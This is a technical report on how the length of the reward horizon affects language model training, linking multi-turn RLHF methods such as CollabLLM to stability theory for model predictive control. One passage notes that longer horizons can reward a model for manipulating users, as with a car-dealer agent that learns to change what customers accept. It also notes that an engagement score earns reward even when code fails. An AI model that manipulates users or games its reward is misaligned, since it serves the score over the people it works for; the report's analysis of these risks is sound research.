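# How the Length of the Reward Horizon Shapes Incentives in Language Model Training

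## What the reward horizon is and how it enters language model training

Reinforcement learning trains a system by scoring its actions and making those with a high score, or reward, more likely. Language model developers use it in the later stages of training, once a model can continue text fluently, to shape how the model answers people. They have to decide which consequences of an answer count towards its reward. The reward may depend on the answer alone, or also on the user's next message, the rest of the conversation, or what the user does the following week. The *reward horizon* is how far into the future an answer's consequences count towards its reward.

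### The basic terms

A *policy* is the rule by which a system picks its actions. A language model's policy assigns a probability to every possible reply, given the conversation so far. A *reward* is the number the system receives after an action. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, illustrates both with a thermostat that earns one point whenever the room is within two degrees of 70°F and nothing otherwise. If the room starts at 65°F, the thermostat earns nothing at that moment whether it switches the heater on or leaves it off, so the only reason to switch it on is to earn rewards later.

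A *value function* gives the expected total reward from each situation onward under a given policy. The *action-value* is the expected total if a particular action is taken now and the policy is followed afterwards. Designers often shrink later rewards using a *discount factor* δ between 0 and 1, so that the total becomes r₀ + δr₁ + δ²r₂ and so on. At δ = 0 only the immediate reward counts, so the thermostat in the cold room gains nothing by acting.

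*Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) applied these methods to chat assistants but dropped most of the time dimension. People compare several replies to the same prompt, a second network (the reward model) learns to predict their preferences, and the language model is then trained to score well on the reward model. For InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model of this kind, labellers ranked four to nine replies per prompt. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes the setup as a "bandit environment", meaning a one-step decision problem. A prompt arrives, the model replies, the reward model scores the reply, and the episode ends. Lambert notes that RLHF usually has one step and no discounting, whereas standard reinforcement learning has episodes of many steps.

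A reward can have a short horizon even when it is computed from a long conversation. The preference model in Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) receives the full dialogue as context, but it is trained to evaluate only the final response. Its score therefore doesn't reflect what happens after that response.

### One ambiguous request

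Scoring replies one at a time can penalize clarifying questions when a request has more than one meaning. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, give the example of a request containing the ambiguous word "football". GPT-4 and Gemini each assumed one meaning and answered. Suppose that half the people who send this request mean American football and half mean association football. A direct answer satisfies half of them, for an average score of 0.5. A clarifying question scores 0 if only that reply is scored for correctness, because it contains no answer. If the score also covers the next turn, after each person has named a game and the model can answer accordingly, the average can reach 1.

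Zhang and colleagues suspect that ordinary preference labels teach models to presume what users mean, because annotators who see only the next reply may prefer a complete answer to a clarifying question. They propose simulating the user's answer and the model's follow-up before anyone assigns a preference. Clarifying questions are then ranked by the share of users who end up with the answer they expected. A direct answer is preferred in a tie, so the model has no reason to ask when everyone reads a request the same way.

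Questions also take up the user's time. The reward in *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play* (2025) includes a penalty for each question, so asking raises the expected reward when the expected gain in accuracy exceeds that penalty. With a penalty of 0.1, the model should ask about the football request, because asking raises expected accuracy by 0.5. If 95 per cent of senders meant the same game, the gain would be at most 0.05, and the model should answer without asking.

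In *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback*, Shani, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) think that even careful human raters would find it very hard to fix this problem without seeing what happens later in the conversation. The value of a question depends on how the user reacts and how the model uses that reaction, and a rater who sees only the question can see neither. Shani and colleagues therefore collect preferences between two whole conversations, and treat single-turn RLHF as the special case with a horizon of one step.

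### Scoring a reply by what follows it

A *conversation-level reward* is a score for a whole conversation. The survey *Beyond Single-Turn* (2025) describes a broader shift in research from optimising single responses to optimising entire conversations. Training still has to adjust individual replies, so it needs a way to turn the conversation's score into a training signal for each one.

CollabLLM, a training method from Stanford, Microsoft and Georgia Tech, does this by simulation. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *COLLABLLM*, define the *multiturn-aware reward* of a reply as the conversation-level reward to expect once the model has given that reply. In slightly simplified notation:

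MR(m | h, g) = E[ R*(h, m, f | g) ]

Here h is the history, including the user's latest message, and m is the reply being evaluated. f is the unknown future turns, and g is the user's goal, such as a finished article or the solution to a maths problem. R* is the conversation-level reward, which scores the history, reply and future turns together against the goal. E is the average over the futures that could follow the reply. In the terms above, the whole expression is an action-value. The reply is the action, and the model's current policy generates its later turns.

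Sampling f requires someone to play the user. Real people would be far too slow and expensive, so Wu and colleagues use a *user simulator*, a second language model (GPT-4o-mini) instructed to act as a person with a goal. For document writing, the simulator's prompt contains the target document. It is told to start with vague or incomplete demands, make occasional mistakes, mention personal preferences and end the chat once its goal is met. Similarly, the simulator in *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (2026) has the reference answer from the start and reveals information gradually. The assistant being trained is never shown the goal and has to work it out through the conversation.

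Simulating every conversation to its end would take a lot of compute, so a *rollout window* w caps the number of further turns, each consisting of a user message and a model reply. With w = 0, the method scores the reply without simulating any further turns. With w = 1, it also includes the user's response and the model's next reply, which is enough to give the football question credit. Wu and colleagues trained with w = 2 and averaged three simulated futures per reply. They used the scores either as the reward in reinforcement learning or to rank candidate replies and train the model to prefer the higher-scoring one.

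What the model learns depends heavily on what goes into R*, which in CollabLLM is a sum of three parts:

- Task success compares the final product of the conversation with a reference. For code this is the share of tests passed, for a document its textual similarity to the target.
- A token penalty charges for the text that the user has to read and write, up to a maximum of 1. At the setting for coding and maths, a thousand tokens cost 0.5 and the charge stops growing at two thousand.
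- An engagement score between 0 and 1 comes from another language model acting as judge.

A coding conversation of a thousand tokens that ends in correct code, with an engagement score of 0.8, would thus earn 1 − 0.5 + 0.8 = 1.3. The same conversation ending in useless code would still earn 0.3, because engagement is rewarded separately from success and on the same scale.

Wu and colleagues illustrate the effect of these choices with one example. A user asks for a function that splits a text file into words with NLTK, a Python library for processing language. One reply writes the code at once and silently decides to convert the text to lower case and remove punctuation and common words. The other asks the user about such choices first. A judge of immediate helpfulness prefers the code, which looks more complete. Both replies score zero on immediate task success, since the code is wrong and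 the question contains none. When the token penalty and the engagement score are added, still at w = 0, the question scores slightly higher. Its lead is much larger under the multiturn-aware reward, especially at w = 2 and w = 3, because by then the user's answers have led to code that passes every test. Most of the question's advantage in this case therefore comes from the longer window, but a little exists before any simulation and comes from the token penalty and engagement score, which don't depend on whether the code works. Across their test tasks, the trained models also did better than the untrained baselines.

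Instead of using simulation, a developer can let each conversation run to its end, collect the rewards and then divide the credit among the replies. *UserRL* (2025) compares several ways to do this. One gives every turn equal credit. Another, "reward-to-go", credits each turn with the discounted sum of the rewards from that turn onwards, so a question that brought no reward itself still receives some credit for a later answer. *Implicit Turn-wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to divide the credit using final outcomes. In a maths tutoring conversation that the paper follows through training, the opening turn, which clears up an ambiguity, ranks highest from the twentieth training step onwards.

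Wu and colleagues object that scores from completed conversations only show which replies tend to accompany good outcomes, whereas simulating different replies from the same point shows each reply's effect. This objection applies most strongly to fixed conversation logs, because a model that samples its own replies during training also tries alternatives, though with noisier results.

### Five meanings of "horizon"

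Researchers use the word "horizon" for at least five quantities, and a result about one need not hold for another.

The rollout window is a hard cutoff. With w = 2, what happens in the third turn after a reply doesn't affect that reply's reward, however much it matters to the user.

A discount factor δ below 1 gradually reduces the weight of later rewards. The weights 1, δ, δ² and so on add up to 1/(1 − δ), which is a rough measure of the horizon's effective length. This gives about 10 steps for δ = 0.9 and about 100 for δ = 0.99. The measure is rough because rewards beyond that length still count. At δ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away keeps about a third of its weight. Researchers differ on whether conversations need discounting. *Iterative Policy Optimization* (2025) sets up multi-turn RLHF with a discount factor below 1, while Wang and colleagues set it to 1, arguing that a dialogue ends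 after finitely many turns.

Episode length is the number of turns before the interaction stops. It limits how far a window can reach. When only three turns remain, a ten-turn window covers no more than a three-turn window would. But a long episode does not guarantee a long reward horizon. In a ten-turn conversation with w = 2, the score for the opening reply depends on only three of the ten turns.

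The delay before feedback arrives is different from the reward horizon, though the two are easy to confuse. *Iterative Policy Optimization* describes sales and support conversations in which a purchase or a resolved issue becomes known only after a later customer message. Grading a reply a week late from its text alone delays the feedback but does not lengthen the horizon. If a user acts on the advice and grades it a week later, however, the reward reflects that week's events, even though no turns were simulated. *Reinforcing Multi-Turn Reasoning in LLM Agents via Fine-Grained Reward Structure* (2025) compares giving rewards turn by turn with merging them into one sum at the end. Both schemes give a conversation the same total, so without discounting they favour the same policies, but they differ in how easily training can work out which turn deserved the credit.

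Finally, people use "time horizon" to mean the length of task a model can complete, usually measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. This sense describes capability, which can vary independently of the reward horizon. For example, a model that can do a week's work may have been trained on rewards that covered only one reply at a time. The rest of this report does not use the term in this sense.

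### Looking ahead in control engineering

Engineers who run chemical plants and robots face a similar problem. Ideally they would minimise costs over an unlimited future, but that calculation is typically intractable. *Model predictive control* (MPC) instead solves a shorter problem at every step. The controller measures the state of the system, uses a model to find the lowest-cost sequence of actions over the next N steps, and carries out only the first action before measuring and planning again. N is the *prediction horizon*, and the behaviour that results from this replanning is the *closed loop*, which can differ from every individual plan. The designer can also add a *terminal cost*, which estimates the costs beyond step N. *Synthesis of Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning*, a survey by Reiter, Hoffmann and colleagues (2025), reports that a good estimate allows a shorter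 horizon and that the estimate's quality matters less as the horizon grows. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) adds that with careful design the closed loop can come close to the infinite-horizon optimum. In CollabLLM, a reply plus w simulated turns corresponds to N = w + 1 steps, although CollabLLM simulates turns only during training, while an MPC controller plans as it operates.

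Control theory has theorems on how far ahead is far enough, for stability among other things, so it is a natural place to look for guidance on reward horizons. For language models, the questions are whether looking further ahead helps the user and whether it rewards influencing the user. The football request suggests that it helps. Shani and colleagues supply an example of it rewarding influence, though they offer it as an argument for conversation-level feedback. A seller who opens with too high a price seems to make a bad move when that turn is judged alone, but the move may be good as part of a strategy to raise the final sale price. In one of their experiments, the agent is a car dealer and its reward is the price. The longer horizon works here as it does for the clarifying question, by crediting the agent for its effect on what the other person does next, and it does not distinguish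 learning what a customer wants from changing what the customer will accept. CollabLLM's formula gives some protection because the goal g stays fixed during the conversation, whereas a reward that comes from real users' later behaviour has no such fixed goal.

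## How long a controller must look ahead to stay stable

In the simplest form of MPC, the designer adds no terminal cost, so the prediction horizon N is a hard cutoff, like CollabLLM's rollout window. Control theorists have proved conditions under which such a controller still brings a system to its target, and upper bounds on how much its total cost exceeds that of a controller that plans over an unlimited future. Minimising costs in control theory is equivalent to maximising rewards in reinforcement learning, because a cost is a negative reward.

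### Planned costs and actual costs

A state x describes the system at one moment, for example the water levels in a set of connected tanks. The controller chooses an action u, and a known function f gives the next state, x⁺ = f(x, u). The *stage cost* ℓ(x, u) is the cost of that step. In the standard theory it penalises distance from a target state, so it is zero when the system rests at the target and positive everywhere else. The smallest stage cost that any action can achieve in state x is written ℓ_min(x).

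Grüne's survey *Dynamic Programming, Optimal Control and Model Predictive Control* compares three totals:

- V_N(x) is the lowest possible total cost over the next N steps, starting from x.
- V_∞(x) is the lowest possible total cost over an unlimited future.
- J(x) is the closed-loop cost, which the system actually incurs when the controller keeps replanning with horizon N.

A short plan leaves out later costs, so V_N(x) is never larger than V_∞(x). J(x) is never smaller than V_∞(x), because V_∞(x) is the lowest cost any controller can achieve. The theory bounds how much J(x) can exceed V_∞(x).

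The target is *asymptotically stable* if a system that starts near it stays near it and eventually converges to it. *Stability and Performance Guarantees for MPC Algorithms without Terminal Constraints* (Pannek and Worthmann, 2011) combines both requirements into one condition. After n steps, the distance from the target must be at most β(d, n), where d is the initial distance and β approaches zero as d approaches zero and also as n grows. Convergence alone is not enough, because a system could start arbitrarily close to the target and still move far away before converging.

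### How optimal plans can add up to a bad result

Suppose a machine has drifted off its setting, which costs 1 per hour until it is reset. Resetting it costs 3 in the hour of the reset and nothing afterwards. Over an unlimited future the best choice is to reset it immediately, so V_∞ = 3. A controller that looks ahead N = 2 hours finds that leaving the machine alone costs only 2 over that period, so it doesn't reset it. It makes the same choice every hour. Each plan is optimal over its two hours, but the machine is never reset and the total cost grows without limit. At N = 3 the two options tie, and from N = 4 onwards the controller resets the machine immediately.

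Looking further ahead can only help in this example, but in other systems it can make a stable closed loop unstable. *Stability and performance analysis of NMPC* (Köhler, Zeilinger and Grüne, 2021) simulates six masses in a row, connected by springs and dampers. The controller pushes the last mass, mainly to bring the first one to rest at a given position. With one choice of cost weights, the closed loop is unstable at N = 2, stable at N = 3, and unstable again at N = 4 and N = 5. The chain settles down by itself if nobody pushes it, so the controller can do worse than no controller at all.

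The failure can also take time to appear. With N = 5, the chain at first moves almost exactly as it would under the optimal controller. Then small oscillations grow until the controller alternates indefinitely between pushing as hard as it can in one direction and in the other. Köhler and colleagues point out that an engineer who tuned the controller using short trials could easily have concluded that it was working well. In their second example, a system of four water tanks, planning 14 steps (42 seconds) ahead still fails to bring the water to the desired levels.

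### The inequality behind the guarantee

The proof of stability tracks how the planned cost V_N changes from one step to the next. After finding the best N-step plan from x, the controller carries out the first step, incurs a cost of ℓ(x, u) and arrives at x⁺. The remaining N − 1 steps are the best plan of that length from x⁺. If the controller finished the old plan, the remaining cost would therefore be lower than V_N(x) by exactly ℓ(x, u).

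But the controller makes a new plan of N steps, which takes in one step more at the far end. That step can add to the total. The planned cost still falls as long as the addition is smaller than the payment just made, and the *relaxed Lyapunov inequality* expresses this:

V_N(x) ≥ V_N(x⁺) + α · ℓ(x, u)

Here α is greater than 0 and at most 1, and it must be the same in every state. The inequality holds exactly when extending the plan from x⁺ by one step adds no more than (1 − α) · ℓ(x, u) to its cost. V_N serves as a Lyapunov function, a quantity that keeps falling until the system reaches its target, like the energy of a pendulum with friction. The inequality is "relaxed" because V_N only has to fall by a fraction α of the stage cost. *On the Performance of Receding Horizon Controllers* (2008) calls this inequality the "cornerstone" of its analysis.

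Adding up the inequality over the first K steps gives the bound on cost. All the intermediate values of V_N cancel, which leaves

α · (stage costs of the first K steps) ≤ V_N(x₀) − V_N(x_K) ≤ V_N(x₀) ≤ V_∞(x₀)

where x₀ is the initial state and x_K the state after K steps. This holds however large K is, so the closed-loop cost J(x₀) is at most V_∞(x₀)/α. As Braun, Pannek and Worthmann (2014), in *Predictive Control Algorithms*, read it, α = 0.5 means that the controller costs at most twice as much as the infinite-horizon optimum.

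Convergence follows from the same sum. If infinitely many stage costs have a finite total, they must tend to zero, and a stage cost near zero means a state near the target. Stability also requires that a system starting near the target stay near it, so V_N must be small there. The growth bounds in the next step ensure this, provided ℓ_min is small near the target.

In the machine example with N = 2, V_N stays at 2 every hour, so the inequality holds only with α = 0, which gives no guarantee.

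### From controllability to a value of α

Checking the inequality directly would mean computing V_N in every state, which is usually impractical. Grüne (2007), in *Analysis and design of unconstrained nonlinear MPC schemes for finite and infinite dimensional systems*, derives α instead from an assumption about how easily the system can recover. From every state x, there must be some sequence of actions that keeps the stage cost n steps later at or below

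C · σⁿ · ℓ_min(x)

with C at least 1 and σ between 0 and 1. The *overshoot* C allows costs to rise before they fall, and the *decay rate* σ limits how slowly they fall afterwards. This is a controllability assumption. It only requires that such a sequence exists. The sequence need not be optimal, and the controller need not know it.

Adding up the first k of these costs gives the growth bounds

V_k(x) ≤ γ_k · ℓ_min(x), with γ_k = C(1 + σ + … + σᵏ⁻¹).

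The growth bounds γ_k never exceed C/(1 − σ). Often a single constant γ, at least as large as every γ_k, is enough. The best achievable total cost is then at most γ times the smallest possible cost of the present step. In the machine example, γ_k equals k up to k = 3 and then stays at 3, because the reset caps the cost. *Analysis of Unconstrained Nonlinear MPC Schemes with Time Varying Control Horizon* (Grüne, Pannek and colleagues, 2012) derives its guarantees directly from the growth bounds, which generally gives better guarantees than deriving them from C and σ.

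The growth bounds restrict the stage costs λ₀, λ₁, …, λ_{N−1} of an optimal plan. The part of the plan from any step k onwards is itself optimal, so the growth bound applies to it too, and the costs from step k to the end add up to at most γλ_k. Each stage cost is therefore at least 1/γ of the total from that step onwards. With γ = 4, at most 3λ₀ remains after the first step, and each later step reduces the remainder by at least a quarter, so the last stage cost λ_{N−1} is at most 3 · (3/4)ᴺ⁻² · λ₀.

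After its first step, the controller needs a plan that reaches one step further. It can follow the old plan until the last step, then replace that step with the best two-step plan. By the growth bound, those two steps cost at most 4λ_{N−1}. The step they replace cost λ_{N−1}, so the extension adds at most 3λ_{N−1}, which is no more than 9 · (3/4)ᴺ⁻² · λ₀. For N ≥ 10, this is less than λ₀, the cost of the step just taken, so V_N must decrease.

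The argument is simple but wasteful, because the new plan could also leave the old one earlier, at whichever step makes it cheapest. Grüne's 2007 paper turns all these possibilities into a linear program, an optimisation problem with only linear conditions, which searches for the worst list of stage costs that the growth bounds allow. Grüne, Pannek and colleagues (2010), in an earlier version of *Analysis of unconstrained nonlinear MPC schemes with time varying control horizon*, solved the program exactly. When the controller replans after every step, the result is

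α_N = 1 − (γ_N − 1) · ∏(γ_j − 1) / [∏γ_j − ∏(γ_j − 1)]

where each product runs from j = 2 to N. For γ = 4 this brings the required horizon down from 10 steps to 6. More generally, the exact solution roughly halves the horizon that the simple argument needs.

For the machine, γ₂ = 2 and γ₃ = γ₄ = 3. The formula gives α = 0 at N = 2 and N = 3, and 1 − (2 · 4)/(18 − 4) = 0.43 at N = 4. This puts the threshold exactly where the controller starts to reset the machine. The cost bound is looser, allowing a closed-loop cost of up to 7 at N = 4, when the actual cost is 3.

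### Why costly corrections need longer plans

With the same γ at every step, the formula becomes

α_N = 1 − (γ − 1)ᴺ / [γᴺ⁻¹ − (γ − 1)ᴺ⁻¹].

For γ = 2, α is 0 at N = 2, 0.67 at N = 3 and 0.86 at N = 4, so three steps are enough for stability, with a closed-loop cost at most 1.5 times the optimum. For γ = 4, α is negative at N = 5. It reaches 0.07 at N = 6, which guarantees stability but allows a cost up to 15 times the optimum. At N = 10 it is 0.76, which limits the cost to about a third above the optimum. The table gives the horizons for these and two larger values of γ.

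| Growth bound γ | Shortest N that guarantees stability (α > 0) | Shortest N that guarantees at most twice the optimal cost (α ≥ 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 6 | 8 |
| 10 | 23 | 29 |
| 20 | 60 | 73 |

The reason is the trade-off in the machine example. γ compares the cost of correcting a problem with the lowest possible cost of the current step. When γ is large, a short plan favours tolerating the problem, because only a long plan includes enough of the continuing cost to outweigh the cost of correction. In terms of the proof, an optimal plan for a system with γ = 20 may incur as little as a twentieth of the remaining cost at each step. Much of the cost can therefore fall near the end of the plan, and the controller can postpone it again each time it replans. For large γ, the shortest stabilising horizon grows like γ ln γ, somewhat faster than γ itself.

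Engineers can sometimes calculate γ for a real design. Schurig, Ohlin and colleagues (2026), in *Model Predictive Control for Constrained Linear Positive Systems on Graphs*, consider goods moving through a network of five stores to a destination, with limits on what each store can hold and each link can carry. They take a simple rule that respects the limits and compute its total cost. The optimal cost can't be higher, so the rule gives a growth bound, and its best version yields γ = 6.4. The formula then guarantees stability from N = 12. They chose N = 16, the first horizon with α above 0.5, and in their simulation the MPC controller's total cost was 56.5, compared with 112 for the simple rule.

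Replanning less often is another way to stop the controller from putting off costs. If it carries out half of each plan before making a new one, the horizon needed for stability grows only in proportion to γ, at about 1.4γ. For γ = 20, that means 28 steps instead of 60. But the controller then does not respond to anything unexpected for half the horizon, so Braun and colleagues design their method to return to frequent replanning wherever the inequality permits it.

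### Overshoot and decay

A single γ does not show when the costs of a correction fall, which can matter more than their total. If C = 1, the stage cost can be made to shrink from the first step, and the formula reduces to α_N = 1 − σᴺ, which is positive for every horizon, however slow the decay. With σ = 0.9, the growth bounds approach 10, yet α is 0.19 at N = 2. With a constant growth bound of 10, which allows the whole cost to fall in the first step, the guarantee only starts at N = 23.

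Fast decay does not make up for overshoot in the same way. If C = 4, there is no guarantee at N = 5 even if the stage cost drops to almost nothing after the first step. For any horizon and any decay rate, a small enough overshoot ensures stability, but for a given overshoot above 1, there may be no decay rate that ensures it. A slow recovery is therefore less of a problem for a short plan than one in which things get worse first, as when a clarifying question uses up a turn before it helps.

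### A sharp bound for the class, a loose one for each system

An engineer who knows only C and σ cannot safely use a horizon shorter than the threshold. Grüne proved that whenever α_N is negative, there is a system that satisfies the controllability assumption but that the controller fails to stabilise. The proof covers controllers that replan after every step, and it requires regular growth bounds, which exponential decay always provides.

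Most systems are not the worst case, though. Pannek and Worthmann give an example with two state variables and N = 3. From some starting points V_N rises in the first step, so α is negative there, but the system still converges quickly. Over two steps, V_N falls from every starting point. The inequality is thus sufficient for stability but not necessary.

Braun and colleagues measured the gap for a model of an electrical generator. To find the growth bounds, they computed low-cost plans of increasing length from each state in a grid, divided the costs by the smallest stage cost in that state, and kept the largest ratio. With these bounds, the formula guaranteed stability for a horizon of 2.6 time units. When they checked the inequality itself at every grid point, it held at 0.45, less than a fifth of that. Schurig and colleagues note that the gap arises partly because the theory prescribes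 the same horizon for every starting state, including those from which recovery is easy.

The guarantee also depends on idealised conditions. The function f must describe the real system exactly, because the proof assumes the system reaches the state the plan predicted. The controller must find the true optimum every time, because the proof treats the rest of each plan as optimal. The growth bounds must also hold in every state, which tends to exclude unstable systems and those with hard limits on their state. For such systems, researchers prove stability only for a certain region of starting states. *On the recursive feasibility and stability of MPC without terminal constraints* (Perez, Sanchez and colleagues, 2026), for instance, appends a weighted tail to each plan and shows that the region grows with the weight.

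### When the stage cost misses part of the state

So far the stage cost has been positive everywhere except at the target, but many practical costs don't meet this condition. If the cost in the chain of masses measured only the position of the first mass and the force applied, it would be zero whenever that mass passed through its resting position with no force applied, even if the other five were swinging. No γ could then satisfy the growth bound, because it would have to limit a positive total cost to a multiple of zero.

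Köhler and colleagues replace the requirement with a weaker one, *cost detectability*. Deviations may escape the stage cost for a while, but not forever. Let s(x) measure how far the whole state is from the target. There must be a function W, never negative and at most a fixed multiple of s, such that

W(x⁺) − W(x) ≤ ℓ(x, u) − ε · s(x)

for some ε > 0. Whenever the stage cost is zero and the system is off target, W has to fall by at least ε · s(x). Since W can't go below zero, this cannot continue indefinitely, and sooner or later the deviation must show up in the stage cost. A finite total cost then again forces the system towards the target.

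The rest of the argument carries over, with growth bounds relative to s(x) and with V_N + W as the quantity that falls. In the special case W = s, stability is certain if

N > 1 + [ln γ − ln ε] / [ln(1 + γ) − ln(1 + γ − ε)].

When the stage cost reveals less, ε is smaller and the required horizon is longer. For γ = 4, the required horizon is 21 steps at ε = 0.5 and 184 steps at ε = 0.1.

Köhler and colleagues used both versions of the theory to repair the controller for the chain. With the original weights, the theory guaranteed stability only at horizons far above 100,000 steps, too long to be practical. They then changed the stage cost. Penalizing the positions and speeds of all six masses much more heavily reduced γ, and the theory guaranteed stability at N = 31. A large penalty on the pushing force reduced the guaranteed horizon to a single step. This works because the chain comes to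 rest by itself, and a controller heavily penalized for pushing applies little force.

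## What a terminal cost adds to a short horizon

A controller can keep its plan short and add a terminal cost F(x), where x is the plan's final state, instead of planning further ahead. It then minimises the sum of the stage costs over N steps and F(x).

### Why an exact estimate makes one step enough

*Bellman's equation* splits the lowest possible cost into the cost of the present step and the lowest possible cost of everything after it. For an unlimited future it reads

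V_∞(x) = min over u of [ℓ(x, u) + V_∞(f(x, u))].

With N steps, V_N replaces V_∞ on the left and V_{N−1} replaces it on the right. *Discounted MPC and infinite-horizon optimal control under plant-model mismatch* (Moldenhauer, Worthmann and colleagues, 2026) gives conditions under which both versions hold and an optimal action exists in every state.

The right-hand side is the problem a controller solves when N = 1 and F = V_∞. The controller's action is therefore the first action of an optimal infinite plan. The same holds in every later state, so the closed-loop cost equals V_∞ and a longer plan could not lower it.

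The machine that has drifted off its setting costs 1 per hour until someone resets it for 3. V_∞ is 3 for the drifted machine and 0 once it is reset. With these values as the terminal cost and N = 1, leaving the machine alone costs 1 + 3 = 4 and resetting it costs 3. The controller therefore resets it immediately, whereas without a terminal cost it needed N = 4 to do so.

The estimate doesn't have to be exact. If F assigns a cost of c to a drifted machine, leaving it alone for N hours costs N + c, so the controller resets it whenever N + c is more than 3. Any c above 2 is enough when N = 1, and any c above 1 when N = 2. Only differences in F between states matter, because adding the same amount to F everywhere raises the cost of every plan equally.

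### How good the estimate has to be

Engineers rarely know V_∞. The classical design instead uses a *control Lyapunov function*, which is zero at the target, positive elsewhere, and satisfies the following condition. In every state x there is an action u with

ℓ(x, u) + F(f(x, u)) ≤ F(x).

In other words, F falls by at least the cost of the step. The extra step at the end of each new plan then adds nothing to the total, so the planned cost falls by the full stage cost at every step. This gives α = 1 for every N. Applying the inequality repeatedly also shows that F is at least V_∞. For the machine, the condition requires c to be at least 3.

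A function that meets this condition everywhere is usually hard to find, so designers often use a *local* control Lyapunov function, which meets it only near the target, and require every plan to end in that region. This requirement reduces the set of starting states from which the controller has a valid plan.

Köhler and colleagues drop the requirement that F meet the condition exactly. They allow the left-hand side to be as large as (1 + ε_F) · F(x), where ε_F = 0 is the classical case and a large ε_F means a poor estimate. Let γ_F be the growth bound for plans that include the terminal cost. When the stage cost is positive everywhere except at the target, stability is certain if

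N > 1 + [ln γ_F − ln(1 + 1/ε_F)] / [ln γ_F − ln(γ_F − 1)].

When γ_F = 4, a very poor estimate leaves the required horizon at 6 steps, the same as with no terminal cost. The horizon falls to 4 steps when ε_F = 1 and to 3 when ε_F = 0.5. A single step is enough once ε_F is below 1/(γ_F − 1), which is one third here. In the machine example, where γ_F = 3, this happens exactly when c exceeds 2.

One way to make ε_F small is to simulate a simple control rule known to work for M steps from the end of the plan, and use the total cost of those steps as F. The controller does not have to optimise this tail, so computing it takes little work. Suppose the rule keeps the stage cost n steps later below 2 · 0.8ⁿ times the smallest possible cost of the present step. Then γ_F is at most 10, and ε_F is 1.6 for M = 1 and 0.05 for M = 10, so the longer tail gives stability at every horizon.

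Köhler and colleagues added a tail of ten steps and increased the penalty on the state for their chain of six masses, which had been unstable at N = 5. With N still at 5, the chain then moved almost as it would under the infinite-horizon optimal controller. Simply multiplying the normal penalty on the final state by ten did little to shorten the horizons for which their guarantees held.

### When the terminal cost is too large

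A terminal cost that is too low lets the controller put off a correction, while one that is too high makes it rush. Suppose the machine can also be corrected gradually, at a cost of 1 per hour for two hours. The optimal cost is then 2 for the drifted machine and 1 for a half-corrected one. If F equals these values and N = 1, the controller chooses the gradual correction, at 1 + 1 = 2. If F is ten times too large, the same choice appears to cost 1 + 10 = 11, so the controller chooses the immediate reset at a cost of 3. At N = 2, the whole gradual correction fits inside the plan, so the controller chooses it even with F too large.

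Köhler and colleagues bound this loss. If F is at most c_F times the smallest possible stage cost, the closed-loop cost satisfies

α · J(x) ≤ [1 + c_F(1 − 1/γ_F)ᴺ] · V_∞(x).

With α = 1, γ_F = 4 and c_F = 10, this allows a cost 8.5 times the optimum at N = 1, 1.56 times at N = 10 and 1.03 times at N = 20, so an oversized terminal cost matters less as the horizon grows.

The bound also guards against a misreading of α. Grüne and colleagues consider a simple kind of terminal cost, in which the last stage cost of the plan counts ω times. They prove that, if the controller carries out one step at a time, α equals 1 exactly when ω is at least γ_2. This growth bound for two-step plans itself contains the weight:

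γ_2 = c₀ + ωc₁,

where c₀ and c₁ limit the stage costs now and one step later, relative to the smallest possible cost of the present step. A large enough ω therefore exists only if c₁ is below 1, and it must then be at least c₀/(1 − c₁). With an overshoot of C = 2 and a decay rate of σ = 0.4, the weight has to be at least 10. With σ = 0.5, no weight is large enough.

When the plan is weighted, α = 1 doesn't prove that the controller is optimal. The underlying inequality is α · J(x) ≤ V_N(x), where V_N is the cost of the weighted plan and can exceed V_∞. Without a weight, α = 1 does imply optimality, because V_N can't exceed V_∞.

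The difference is visible in the machine example at N = 2 and ω = 3. The immediate reset gives c₀ = 3 and c₁ = 0, so γ_2 = 3 and α = 1. With the weighting, the reset costs 3 and the gradual correction costs 1 + 3 · 1 = 4, so the controller resets the machine. It incurs a cost of 3, which equals the cost of its weighted plan but is 50 per cent more than the true optimum of 2.

### When the cost measures profit

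So far, the designer has chosen a target, and the stage cost has measured the distance from it. In *economic MPC*, the stage cost is instead a quantity such as energy use or lost profit, and the designer doesn't set a target. The natural benchmark is the *optimal steady state*, the state with the lowest stage cost among those in which the system can remain.

The best steady state need not be where the stage cost is lowest. *Economic receding horizon control without terminal constraints* (Grüne, 2013) simulates a chemical reactor whose stage cost is zero at a point where the reactor cannot stay. The lowest stage cost at any of its steady states is about 229 per step.

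For example, a controller that maximises total reward with no terminal value might own an asset that pays 1 per step if kept, or 4 once if sold.

- At N = 1, keeping the asset earns 1 and selling it earns 4, so the controller sells.
- At N = 2, selling immediately earns 4, keeping the asset for both steps earns 2, and keeping it for one step before selling earns 5. The controller therefore keeps it and plans to sell at the next step. When that step arrives, it makes the same comparison and postpones the sale again, so it never sells.
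- At N = 1 with a terminal value of 10 for the kept asset, keeping earns 1 + 10 = 11 against 4, so the controller keeps it.

The sale at the end of the two-step plan is an *end-of-horizon effect*. Nothing after the last step counts, so the plan uses up whatever would have been valuable later. Replanning keeps postponing the sale, so it never happens, and after six steps the controller has earned more than the 5 it planned for. Replanning also keeps postponing the reset of the drifted machine, but that delay does harm.

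A wrong terminal value can also cause harmful postponement. If the asset pays nothing but its terminal value is still 10, an undiscounted controller keeps it however long the horizon is and never earns the 4. Its experience never reveals the mistake, because it never reaches the end of a plan. Overestimating a reward is equivalent to underestimating a cost, and the classical condition rules out such underestimates.

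### The turnpike property

Many economic problems have optimal plans that go to the optimal steady state, stay near it for most of the horizon, and leave towards the end. This is the *turnpike property*, named after the motorway that a driver uses for most of a long journey. More precisely, for any chosen distance, the number of steps that an optimal plan spends further than that from the steady state has an upper bound that does not depend on the horizon length N. Lengthening the plan therefore lengthens the time spent near the steady state. *Stability and performance in transient average constrained economic MPC without terminal constraints* (Rosenfelder, Köhler and Allgöwer, 2019) establishes a property of this kind for controllers that must also keep certain averages within limits.

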